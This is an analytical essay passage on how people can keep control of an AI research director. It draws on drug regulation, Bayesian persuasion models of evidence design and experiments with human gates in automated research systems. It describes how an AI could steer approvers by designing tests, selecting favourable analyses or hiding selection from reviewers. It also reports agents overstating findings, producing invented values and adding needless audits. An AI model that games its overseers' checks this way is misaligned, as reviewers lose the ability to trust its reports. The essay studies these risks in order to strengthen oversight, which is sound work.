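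The law also applies well before a drug goes on sale. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal data and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled. Registration puts what the trial will measure on public record, so the company can't quietly switch to a more flattering measure afterwards.

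Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the US trial registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, two did. Medical care also improved over those years, which makes it harder for new treatments to beat old ones, so registration may not explain all of the drop.

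Many large trials also have an independent monitoring board, which, unlike the company, can see who is taking the drug. In December 2006, the board for a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 people counted 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so and abandoned the drug, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million. A monitoring board can usually only recommend, but a company that ignored such a warning would face lawsuits and would still need the FDA's approval.

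| Control | Would it bind an AI-directed programme? | Whose evidence it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling an unapproved drug | Yes, whoever or whatever designed the drug | Mostly the company's trials, though the FDA can re-analyse the data |
| 30-day wait before human trials | Yes | The company's laboratory and animal studies |
| Trial registration | Yes for trials in people, but not for earlier laboratory work | A public plan that the company wrote |
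| Independent monitoring board | Only through its recommendation and what follows from ignoring it | Trial data that outsiders see before the company does |

The FDA is better informed than most people who approve an AI's work. Its staff can examine records of individual patients and inspect the hospitals that treated them. But they mostly judge experiments that the company designed, and an AI director might design those experiments with FDA approval in mind. The monitoring board comes closest to having information that the AI didn't select, because it reviews deaths, which occur regardless of what anyone hoped to find.

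Drug approval also covers less of an AI's output than it seems to. Vorinostat, the cancer medicine that reduced scarring in Guan and colleagues' liver organoids, is already on the US market. Doctors there can legally prescribe it for a scarred liver without waiting for a trial, although its maker may not advertise it for that purpose. A publication by an AI that looks for new uses of old drugs might persuade doctors to change what their patients take. No law comparable to drug approval covers a mathematical proof, an attack on a cipher or most new ways of training a model.

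### Internal use

An organisation can usually apply its own discovery the day it makes it. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 used the results from each plate to design the next, and no board met to decide whether it should. That was harmless with recipes for making protein. But an AI company might discover a better way to train models, and the next model might then direct later research. If an outside body first learns of the method from a paper, the company may already have used it several times.

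Access to unreleased models matters for the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in internet encryption before they had released the models that helped find them, so restricting the models' release would not have prevented the discovery. The companies now say they are adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards restrict internal use, but the companies impose them on themselves.

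In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a legal check at this stage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Amodei would combine the wait with outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Without that power, the wait would only be a delay. The FDA's 30-day wait, for example, has force because the agency can order a hold.

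A fixed wait slows a company most when its AI is speeding up research most. Suppose a company needs six months to build each much stronger model and starts only after the wait. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle from about 180 days to 255, or by 42%. If help from AI cuts the building time to 60 days, the same wait more than doubles the cycle, to 135 days. In practice the company would keep working during the wait with its staff and older models, so the effect would be smaller.

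The wait may not be enough. Somebody has to decide which models count as much stronger, and the company has most of the measurements. The rule would also have to cover what people learn while testing the model. If a tester asks it for a better training method, the staff could use the answer to build the next model without further help from it. If Chinese companies are only 90 days behind, a wait that applied only in the United States could also use up the entire lead. Supporters might reply that the lead is worth little if nobody has had time to find out what the new model does, but that is unlikely to persuade a company whose rivals don't have to wait.

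### Releases that people can reverse

A developer can reverse some releases. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). As long as a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can narrow access again or switch the model off. It can do neither once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

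A limited release also produces evidence that the AI director didn't write. If the institute sells a new coating to three customers for a year, their complaints reach the board without passing through the AI's summaries. The board can then extend the sale or end it. This works only if the product stays where it was released and any harm shows up in time for the board to act. It would not work for a living bacterium that spreads from the first customer's field.

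Outside authorities can sometimes reverse a company's decision too. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows. If so, American companies already face something like a licensing body. But because it works in secret, outsiders can't check what evidence it uses, or whether it would notice a model that behaved well only while being examined.

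Even an authority that can end all further use may act too late to prevent harm. In its December advisory, which Tsai quotes, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. New encryption will protect later messages but not the data already collected. The institute's board would have a similar problem if it learned in June that a technician had grown a dangerous bacterium for the AI in March. The board could forbid publication and sale and order the staff to destroy the samples, but the AI would keep what it had learned.

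## Can a final approver be steered by whoever designs the evidence?

The institute's board has five weeks for each release decision and judges finished results instead of forecasts. But the AI research director designed the experiments that produced those results. If the director can determine the board's decision by choosing which experiments to run, control over release is worth much less than it seems, and people would do better to keep the choice of experiments for themselves.

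The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that whoever designs a test can influence a decision while reporting every result honestly, even if the person deciding knows exactly what the designer is doing. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and a judge convicts or acquits, but the same numbers work for the institute.

### How 60% pass when 30% are good

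Suppose 30% of the AI's treatments are good, and the board approves any treatment it believes is at least 50% likely to be good. Without a test, the board approves none of them.

To get as many approvals as possible, the AI designs a test that every good treatment passes and that a bad one passes with probability 3/7. Out of 100 treatments, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. A treatment that has passed is therefore exactly 50% likely to be good, and the board approves all 60. Nobody has falsified or hidden anything, and the board approves the 30 bad treatments even though it knows the 3/7 probability and does the arithmetic correctly.

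No other test would get more approvals. The test fails only bad treatments, because failing a good one would waste an approval. The AI also lets through as many bad treatments as it can, so a treatment that passes is only just likely enough to be good for the approver to accept it.

The testing doesn't make the board right more often. If it had rejected everything, it would have been right 70 times out of 100. With the test, it is right about the 30 good treatments it approves and the 40 bad ones it rejects, which is also 70. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) found something similar for a misaligned AI that reports on a series of yes-or-no facts and wants a person to guess "yes" as often as possible. The person does no better than she would by guessing from what she already knew if the facts are independent, and at most one and a half times as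 well if they are related.

The board can protect itself by committing beforehand to a stricter standard. If bad treatments pass with probability x, a treatment that passes is good with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x). That probability is at least 90% only if x is at most 1/21.

| Who designs the test, and the board's standard | Chance that a bad treatment passes | Approved out of 100 | Bad ones approved | Correct decisions |
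|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 50% | 3/7 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| AI, 90% | 1/21 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| Board, with a fully revealing test | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The commitment has to bind the board as well as the AI. The board would rather approve a treatment that is 60% likely to be good than reject it, so if it decides case by case, it will keep making exceptions. An AI that expects exceptions has no reason to aim for 90%. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an approver who could commit might go further and reject anything short of certainty, which would force the designer to reveal everything. This approach requires a test that can deliver certainty.

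Steering also depends on the decision being yes or no. An honest test can't change the board's average belief, so 60 treatments at 50% and 40 at zero still average 30%. If the board released each treatment to a share of customers equal to its confidence that the treatment works, the average release would be 30% whatever test the AI designed, and the AI would gain nothing by blurring the results. But the board would then have to release untested treatments to 30% of customers, which makes sense only for releases it can reverse.

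### When testing costs money

In the example so far, testing is free and the AI never gives up. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a researcher who pays for a stream of results that the approver also sees. Each result raises or lowers their shared belief that the product is good. The researcher profits from approval even if the product is bad, and can continue, apply for approval or give up at any moment.

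They compare three arrangements. Under researcher authority, the researcher can apply only once and the board must answer yes or no, so the researcher applies as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the board to approve. As testing costs and impatience shrink to zero, the outcome approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's result.

If the board can always ask for more evidence, it asks for a lot, because it isn't paying for the research. The researcher expects this and gives up sooner. In the third arrangement, the board announces a standard beforehand, and that standard falls between those of the other two arrangements. Commitment made the board stricter in the earlier example, but here it makes the board more lenient. A board that is free to keep asking for more evidence therefore needs a way to promise that it will stop.

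Their model shows how large the effect can be. This example keeps the 30% starting belief, ignores the cost of delay, and assumes testing is expensive enough that a researcher facing a 50% standard gives up once the belief falls to 10%.

| Board's standard | Belief at which the researcher gives up | Treatments approved | Bad ones among those approved | Good treatments lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
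| 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 17% | 25% | 30% | 42% |
| 90% | Just over 30% | None | – | All |

The 90% standard worked well when testing was free, but now the researcher never starts testing, because its initial belief is already slightly below the level at which it would give up. The board does best with a standard slightly above 70%.

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, found that the board can do even better by lowering its approval standard during the research, which keeps a discouraged researcher from quitting.

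Henry and Ottaviani find that researcher authority is the best arrangement for the two sides together once testing or delay is costly enough. The researcher pays for all the tests but gets only part of the benefit, so it gives up too early under every arrangement, though researcher authority loses the fewest good products. A board that ignores the researcher's profit also sets its standard too high.

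The same thing happens in the worked example. Suppose that an approval is worth 1 to the researcher, and that approving a treatment is worth +1 to the board if it is good and −1 if it is bad. Under the 50% standard, which is researcher authority, the two sides together get about 0.35 per treatment after testing costs, but the board's share is zero. Under the 70% standard, they get 0.20 together, and the board's share is 0.10. Researcher authority has the higher total only because the total includes what the researcher gains from approval. Counting that gain is reasonable for a drug company, whose profits go to people, but much harder to justify for an AI research director whose aims nobody has established.

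An AI director also doesn't pay for its own experiments, so the board could insist on 90% without discouraging it. The danger is instead that the AI keeps testing poor prospects at the institute's expense. A falling standard like McClellan's would benefit the AI.

### Three periods of drug regulation

Henry and Ottaviani apply their model to the history of American drug approval. From 1905 the American Medical Association checked what medicines contained, but companies decided when to stop testing and start selling, and doctors could only accept or reject the evidence they were given. This was close to researcher authority. In 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent had killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before sale. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more, as in the second arrangement. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments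 in 1962 let the FDA set standards before research began.

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the best arrangement for society depends partly on the drug's price. Patients who have to pay a lot become too reluctant to accept a new drug, so above a certain price researcher authority does better. But a high price also makes companies eager to test drugs with poor prospects. A regulator that takes the cost of research into account may then set a standard strict enough to stop some trials from starting. Henry and Ottaviani interpret the FDA's power to put human trials on hold in this way. Of the 1,410 applications the FDA received in 2013, it put 8.9% on hold and later authorised about half of those.

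The standard of evidence also affects which products companies test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a lower standard attracts more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is a placebo and can run a trial for $10 million. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the placebo has a one-in-20 chance of passing, so the trial is worth running if approval would bring in more than $200 million. For an AI whose experiments are programs, an attempt may cost a few dollars. The AI could then afford to submit almost anything, and the 30% in the worked example would fall.

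### Where the models fit an AI badly

These models assume that each side knows what the other wants, that both start from the same beliefs, and that the approver understands the test. All three assumptions can fail at the institute.

The AI has to know the board's standard to aim just above it, and if it were unsure, it would often do better to leave a margin. But the board's past decisions, like the scientist's approvals, probably reveal the standard. Not knowing the AI's aims matters less when the board can see the whole test, because a pass then means the same thing whoever designed it. When the board can't see part of the test, it has to guess what the AI would have left out, and a wrong idea of the AI's aims can lead to a seriously wrong decision.

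If the two sides start from different beliefs, the harm depends on who is wrong. Suppose that the board still thinks 30% of the treatments are good, but the AI has seen early data showing that only 10% are. With the same 3/7 test, 49% of treatments pass and about four in five of those are bad, although the board thinks it is half. If the board is too pessimistic instead, it will reject good treatments. The AI probably also writes the background report from which the board gets its starting belief, so errors are likely to favour approval. (A regulator can allow for some of this. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, work out the best approval threshold when a company has private beliefs about its product, and test their model on drug approval data.)

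A board that doesn't understand the test is in the most danger. If it takes every pass as proof, the AI can design a test that everything passes and get all 100 treatments approved, including 70 bad ones. A board that knows it doesn't understand the test can refuse approval, but it will lose good treatments. People seem to fall somewhere between these two. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on communication in which some participants didn't fully account for the other side having selected the evidence.

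A fourth assumption, that the designer reports results honestly, matters less than it seems to. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the approver reasons perfectly and knows the rules of communication, the designer can't do better than honest reporting, even when the rules permit lying. Lying helps the designer only if the approver takes reports at face value.

### Selection without a strategy

The designer in these models plans to win approval, but an AI with no such plan can arrive at the same test. Suppose the institute keeps the test designs that lead to the most approvals and drops the rest. It will drop designs that fail good treatments, and also designs so lax that the board stops believing them. This leaves the 3/7 test, although nobody intended it. *The Compliance Gap (2026)* argues that training a language model on human approval selects what the model writes in a similar way.

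Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this kind of selection in two open-source systems that run machine-learning projects and write them up. They took five candidate results from each project and swapped the final test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Both systems tended to pick candidates with high test scores. A test score used to choose a result is no longer a fair test of that result, though it is presented as one. Neither system showed any sign of intending to deceive.

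Newer models do it too, at least when asked for an impressive result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for an analysis fixed in advance. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

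Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report the closest experiment to the board's situation in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset, a question and a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Other agents got the opposite belief. They told all the agents to be rigorous. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one.

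The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. On four questions, the groups reached systematically different conclusions from the same data. AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 78% of those. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they judged it without knowing how the agent had arrived at it.

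The effect isn't always so strong. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates hardly moved. The share that came out significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. But the first agent changed its verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis, which would have misled a board that didn't also look at the estimates.

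The agents in these studies were following instructions, and none of the experiments tested an AI with aims of its own. Reviewers often can't see selection in a finished report, and such an AI could exploit that.

### A standard, a full record and a test of the board's own

The board can enforce a 90% standard only if it can check whether a result meets it. Raising a belief from 30% to 90% requires a result at least 21 times as likely from a good treatment as from a bad one. The board would have to fix that threshold, the test and the method of analysis before any data arrive. Otherwise the AI could keep collecting data until the result passed the threshold by chance, and then stop.

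*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) handles lucky stopping with a running score that starts at 1. Each new result multiplies the score by an amount set so that the score isn't expected to rise if the treatment is useless. The chance that a useless treatment ever reaches 21 is then at most 1/21, no matter when the researcher stops. The board doesn't need to know the AI's goals. But the guarantee covers only one score, so an AI that started 20 separate scores for the same treatment and submitted the best would have a much better chance of reaching 21.

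The board therefore also needs a record of every run. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect faulty methods from the finished paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale (2026)* describes the same remedy in commercial experiments, where AI agents readily suggested removing days with unfavourable readings. Analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches for a better result, and the company now audits finished sessions for them.

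Because an AI is a program, the board can also run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues replay an agent on parts of the data to measure how much more often it picks its analysis when the result looks good, then correct the reported significance for this. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to about 5%. The method takes many runs and works only if the agent behaves in the replays as it did the first time. Miao and colleagues have agents map out many reasonable analyses to see whether the reported one is an outlier. Each agent costs only $1.68 and takes 15 minutes.

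Full disclosure can hurt the decision maker, though. Herresthal found in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that a decision maker whose preferences differ enough from her adviser's does at least as well when he tests in private and chooses what to reveal. This is probably because an adviser whose results are all public will stop testing as soon as the record looks good enough. Herresthal's model assumes the two would agree if they knew the truth, which may not hold for an AI director. Fixing the amount of testing would prevent the adviser from stopping early.

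Even a complete record contains only the experiments that the AI chose to run, so the board, like an interpreter, may need to order a test of its own. Suppose the board's test is right 90% of the time, and the board uses it on the 60 treatments that passed the AI's 3/7 test. It would approve 27 good treatments and 3 bad ones, and its correct decisions would rise from 70 to 94 out of 100. If the AI knew about the extra test, it would redesign its own. It would do best to sort the treatments into two groups, one 90% likely to be good and the other 10% likely. The board would approve treatments in the first group even after a bad result on its own test, and those in the second only after a good result. It would then be right 90 times out of 100, which is still far better than 70 but the same as if it had used only its own test.

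Control over release therefore works best when the board also chooses a few of the experiments. With ten releases a year, it would need ten tests, or 2% of the laboratory's 500 experiments. Someone other than the AI would have to design the tests, pick the samples and decide what to measure. If the board tests only whether a treatment works, the AI can still get approval for one that works but also does something nobody thought to test for.

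## What happens when human checks are added or removed at different stages

The institute's board controls release better when it also orders some tests of its own, so the power of one role depends partly on what people do in the others. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue more generally in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* that the reliability of AI-assisted research is a property of its "decision architecture", meaning which choices people and AI components may make, in what order they make them, and how firmly each choice binds what comes later. On this view, no single role constrains an AI research director. A person who chooses a good question can't prevent a bad analysis of it, and even a good judge of the analysis can't rescue the study if its data could never have answered the question.

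Human checks differ in how firmly they bind an AI, and this difference is easy to overlook. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific papers, distinguishes human gates from optional comments on an AI's draft. An institute could have people comment at every stage without having any gates.

Experiments can test this view fairly directly, by keeping the same AI, adding or removing checks, and seeing whether the results change.

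### From 72 failures to 16

Zhu and colleagues' system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for reasoning and turns a dataset into an economics paper in 20 to 25 minutes, at a model cost of about a dollar. In the constrained version, fixed programs prepare the data and calculate the statistics, and a person has to approve the research question, then the method, then publication. In the unconstrained version, the model writes its own code for the data and statistics, and each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends.

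They ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs in all. Three datasets cover people's health today or in recent decades, and the fourth is a population register from Qing-dynasty China. Three social scientists then judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results. They found at least one critical failure in 72 of the 100 unconstrained runs and 16 of the 100 constrained ones.

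| Main failure | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that didn't match the results | 18 | 3 |
| Question the data couldn't answer | 17 | 4 |
| Causal method that wasn't credible | 15 | 5 |
| Data or coding error | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 72 | 16 |

The gap was widest on the Qing-dynasty register, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that checks would help most with data unlike anything in the model's training. A search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned only two results for this register and thousands for each of the others. But the other three datasets don't fit the prediction, because the one with the fewest results, a survey of older Chinese adults, had the smallest gap.

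### Gates and fixed code

The two versions differ in both their human gates and their code, so Zhu and colleagues did another 80 runs on two of the datasets, 20 in each condition, to separate the effects of the gates from those of the code.

| Failed runs out of 20 | Three human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 (0.20) | 7 (0.35) |
| Code written by the AI | 9 (0.45) | 14 (0.70) |

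Gates and fixed code each seem to reduce failures whether or not the other is present, but the evidence for fixed code is stronger. When the runs are pooled, 13 of 40 failed with gates and 21 of 40 without them, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. With fixed code, 11 of 40 failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that gates and fixed code strengthen each other, because removing both led to 14 failures, while adding the separate effects of removing each would predict 12. They call this finding exploratory, and it depends on a difference of two runs.

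It isn't obvious why fixed code helped so much. Only one of the 72 failures in the unconstrained runs was mainly a data or coding error, so the model could evidently write working code. Fixed code may have helped by leaving the model fewer results to choose from. *OmniScientist* (2026) gives some support for this. Its system uses checks written in code to reject faulty work, and over 36 runs about two thirds of the rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, the AI had run many analyses and the draft presented a non-significant result as a finding.

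Whoever writes a system's fixed code decides how it will handle the data before the AI has seen any results, much like someone registering a clinical trial. That person may constrain the research more than someone who approves each study, and doesn't have to be present when it runs.

The experiment can't show which of the three gates mattered, because Zhu and colleagues switched them all on or off together. Nearly all of the benefit might have come from the gate on publication, or from the gate on the question. The runs without gates also lacked the AI agents that assisted with approval at each gate, so some of the benefit may have come from these agents rather than from people. Testing the gates one by one would take little computing but a lot of human attention. To reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 35% to 20%, a team would need about 140 runs with the gate and 140 without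 it.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test of single checks, though the checks were automatic rather than human. The team planted 65 defects in scientific software, made 69 sound changes for comparison, and disabled automatic checks in separate runs. Each time, a reviewing agent caught every defect that the disabled check would have stopped, so the check was redundant for those defects. However, the same reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes, which would make it hard to use. The team could detect this problem only because the test included sound changes.

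Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical rule for where a gate is worth having. In their model, a person divides her effort between a gate at one stage and general oversight of the project. The best share for the gate is (1/a) × ln(χna/z), where a measures how productive her effort is at the gate, z measures how productive it is in general oversight, n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates at that stage, and χ is higher when the candidates are more alike in quality. If a and z are both 3 and χ is 2, she should spend 23% of her effort at the gate when there is one candidate, 77% when there are five, and practically all of it when there are ten. If effort at the gate achieves little, the best share can be zero, which means the stage should run without a gate.

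These figures are illustrative, since the experiment didn't measure any of the four quantities. The model also treats each candidate's quality as a random draw. That is reasonable for an AI that makes mistakes, but an AI director with its own aims might choose which candidates to show.

### When a refusal counts as a success

Zhu and colleagues count a run as a failure only if the study that finally goes forward has a critical defect. A run therefore counts as a success if the person at a gate refuses to publish a flawed study. The unconstrained version has nobody who can refuse, so every run that produces a flawed study counts as a failure.

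This rule considerably affects the comparison. The judges found no credible causal method in 35 of the 100 constrained runs, so the constrained version produced flawed research at least 35% of the time, yet only 16 runs count as failures. If the judges applied the same criteria throughout, at least 19 flawed studies must have ended in a refusal, and at least a third of the 56-point improvement came from stopping bad studies rather than making better ones. Among the studies that went forward, the failure rate was at least 16 out of 81, or 20%.

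The rule is sensible if the aim is to keep bad work out of journals, but someone who refused everything would have had a perfect score. The refusals are the most interesting part of the experiment for the question of leverage, because each one is a case of a person stopping what the AI had produced. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how many refusals there were, at which gates they happened, or how many sound studies people turned down. The judges also weren't supposed to know which version they were looking at, but a record that ends with a human refusal can only have come from the constrained one.

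They describe one refusal in detail. The AI proposed to study whether a health insurance scheme for rural China had affected inflammation, measured by a protein in the blood. The study would compare rural people, whom the scheme covered, with urban people, before and after 2006. The comparison works only if inflammation would have followed parallel trends in the two groups without the scheme. The question was plausible and passed the first gate.

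The fixed code then tested the years before the scheme and showed that the groups had already been diverging far more than chance would explain. In its early drafts, the AI understated this and tried to repair the study by restricting the sample. Over several rounds of review, the problem went from a passing concern to a reason not to publish, and the person responsible for the final check refused to approve the study.

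This case supports the view that the arrangement of roles matters more than any one role. The person who refused had a test result from a program that the AI hadn't written. If the AI had written the code too, it might never have run that test, and she might have seen only a plausible draft. But the second gate is meant to catch this kind of flaw and the study still passed it, which is part of why having three gates helped here.

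An earlier version of HLER shows that giving the model better information can filter out some of the infeasible questions that a human gate would otherwise have to catch. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) used this version, which had only two gates, to compare research questions that the model wrote with and without a description of the dataset. With the description, 69 of 79 questions were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 without it. This improvement came before anyone chose a question. In the one run they describe fully, the researcher then picked the question that the system had ranked first.

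### Early checks, late checks and both

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (*AutoResearchClaw*, 2026) came closer to testing individual stages. Their system takes an idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human input, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Points with human input | Number of points | Valid papers from ten topics | Accepted | Accepted as a share of valid papers |
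|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Early only: literature, hypothesis, design | 3 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Late only: analysis, draft, final quality | 3 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Literature, design, final quality | 3 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All six early and late points | 6 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which makes late human input look better than early input. Across all ten topics, early input and late input each led to three accepted papers, only one more than no input, while the two combined led to seven. The number of checks doesn't fully explain this, because two early checks and one late check did better than three early or three late ones.

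Early human input mostly fixed experiments that couldn't have worked. On one topic, the AI had planned to test 240 combinations of conditions. After the input, the plan had a feasible 60 combinations and suitable statistical tests. However, a sound experiment could still lead to a paper that claimed too much.

Late human input corrected the claims by matching the conclusions to the measurements and stating their limits. It led to some of the best individual papers, but it couldn't provide measurements that the experiment had failed to produce. Four of the ten late-only runs ended without a valid paper. Across all seven schedules, 13 runs ended that way, and 11 of them stopped at an automatic check that blocks drafting when there are no usable measurements.

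On another topic, the AI had to compare ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Without human input, it tested eight methods, got a bias of exactly zero for every one, and wrote the paper anyway. The automatic check on numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real outputs of the program. With human input at six points, the AI was told to make sure the methods gave different results, and the new experiment found real differences. A person who saw only the first paper could have rejected it but couldn't have learned from it which method was best.

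It is harder to explain why input at every stage did worse than input at six points. Liu and colleagues blame approvals at unimportant stages, which they say "add noise without information". But they also say that every schedule delivered the same input at the stages it covered, so the every-stage runs should have received everything useful that the six-point runs did, though the six-point schedule also allowed extra pauses when the system was uncertain. An empty approval shouldn't make a paper worse unless the additional text distracts the model. Chance is at least as good an explanation. If the results for each topic are independent and the schedules are equally good, a gap as large as seven against five would occur about 65% of the time, and one as large as seven against two about 7% of the time.

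But too much checking can get in the way of research. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes chip design projects in which AI agents required one more audit before continuing. In four of the 16 human interventions selected from one project, people cut back reviews and procedures that had displaced the work. In another project, people stopped the agents from making a theorem easier to prove by abandoning the problem it was meant to solve. That took judgement about the goal, which another audit might not have provided.

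### Scripted people and an unnamed judge

Liu and colleagues scripted the human input in AutoResearchClaw and fed it in at chosen stages, rather than having people work alongside the system. The experiment therefore tests where good advice helps, but not whether a person would notice the problem, have time to think about it, insist on a change, or stay attentive over many approvals.

Liu and colleagues don't name the judge that scored the finished papers. In their detailed example, the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 come from the system's own final quality check. If the other scores come from there too, the system was grading its own work, at one of the points where the late script intervened. They also report the number of interventions inconsistently, giving 6 for the six-point schedule and 23 for intervening at every stage in one place, but 19 and 29 in another.

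Human input helped much less in a larger test covering 25 topics, in which two AI reviewers used a detailed marking scheme to score only the experiments and their analysis. The system scored 0.648 out of 1 with human input at six points and 0.596 without any. The benefit might be greater for whole papers, where early mistakes can affect more of the later work, but this result makes the increase from two accepted papers to seven look less reliable.

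Acceptance is a doubtful measure because removing a safeguard can raise it. In a separate test without human input, Liu and colleagues gave the system three attempts at each topic and kept the best paper. Three of the ten papers reached the acceptance score. When they removed the check on numbers, five did, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

Other teams are more cautious about what human gates achieve. *PaperClaw* (2026) compares a paper written with continuous human guidance to one written without any. Both scored 7.0 out of 10, but they were on different topics, so the tie doesn't prove much. Another unattended run stalled before producing any results and scored 3.0, which suggests that guidance helps most when the AI gets stuck. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system for combining the results of medical studies, has five mandatory human gates. Its developers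 describe these as a way to build trust, "rather than proven quality improvements", and leave open whether human oversight makes the system more or less accurate.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, is one example of what people do when nobody assigns them a stage. Every paper had to have an AI as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed all of them, human experts also reviewed the 79 highest-scoring ones, and the organisers accepted 48.

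Authors had to report how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. Papers for which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions (roughly 59) but only 14.9% of accepted papers (roughly seven). About 12% of these papers were accepted, compared with about 21% of the rest.

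Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. They may be right, but with only seven acceptances the gap could easily be chance. The gap also almost disappears under a looser definition that counts papers for which AI did more than half of the work at every stage. These made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that human involvement improved the papers, because authors chose how much to do. Experienced researchers may have been more likely to intervene and better at picking topics, and people may have put more hours into projects that already looked promising. Some people who submitted fully automated papers may have only been trying out the software. Authors also estimated the shares themselves, and at a conference for AI research some may have exaggerated how much the AI did. To separate these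 explanations, the organisers would have had to assign the level of involvement at random.

People were more involved in the hypothesis and the design than in the analysis and the writing. This fits the view that choosing is the most valuable human role, but people may also prefer having ideas to checking references. An automatic search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in more than half of the submissions. Checking references is dull but quite easy, so a little more human work late in the process might have improved many papers.

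### Good research and restraint

All these studies measure the quality of research by an AI that was trying to do what people had asked. None gave the AI a reason to get past the checks, and an AI director with other aims could meet all three of HLER's criteria and still steer the programme.

Adding human checks may help less against an AI director that knows what the checks look for. Suppose an early check and a late check each independently catch half of all honest mistakes. Together they catch 75%. But the AI could choose a plan with a flaw that neither check would catch, and a third check of the same kind might not help either.

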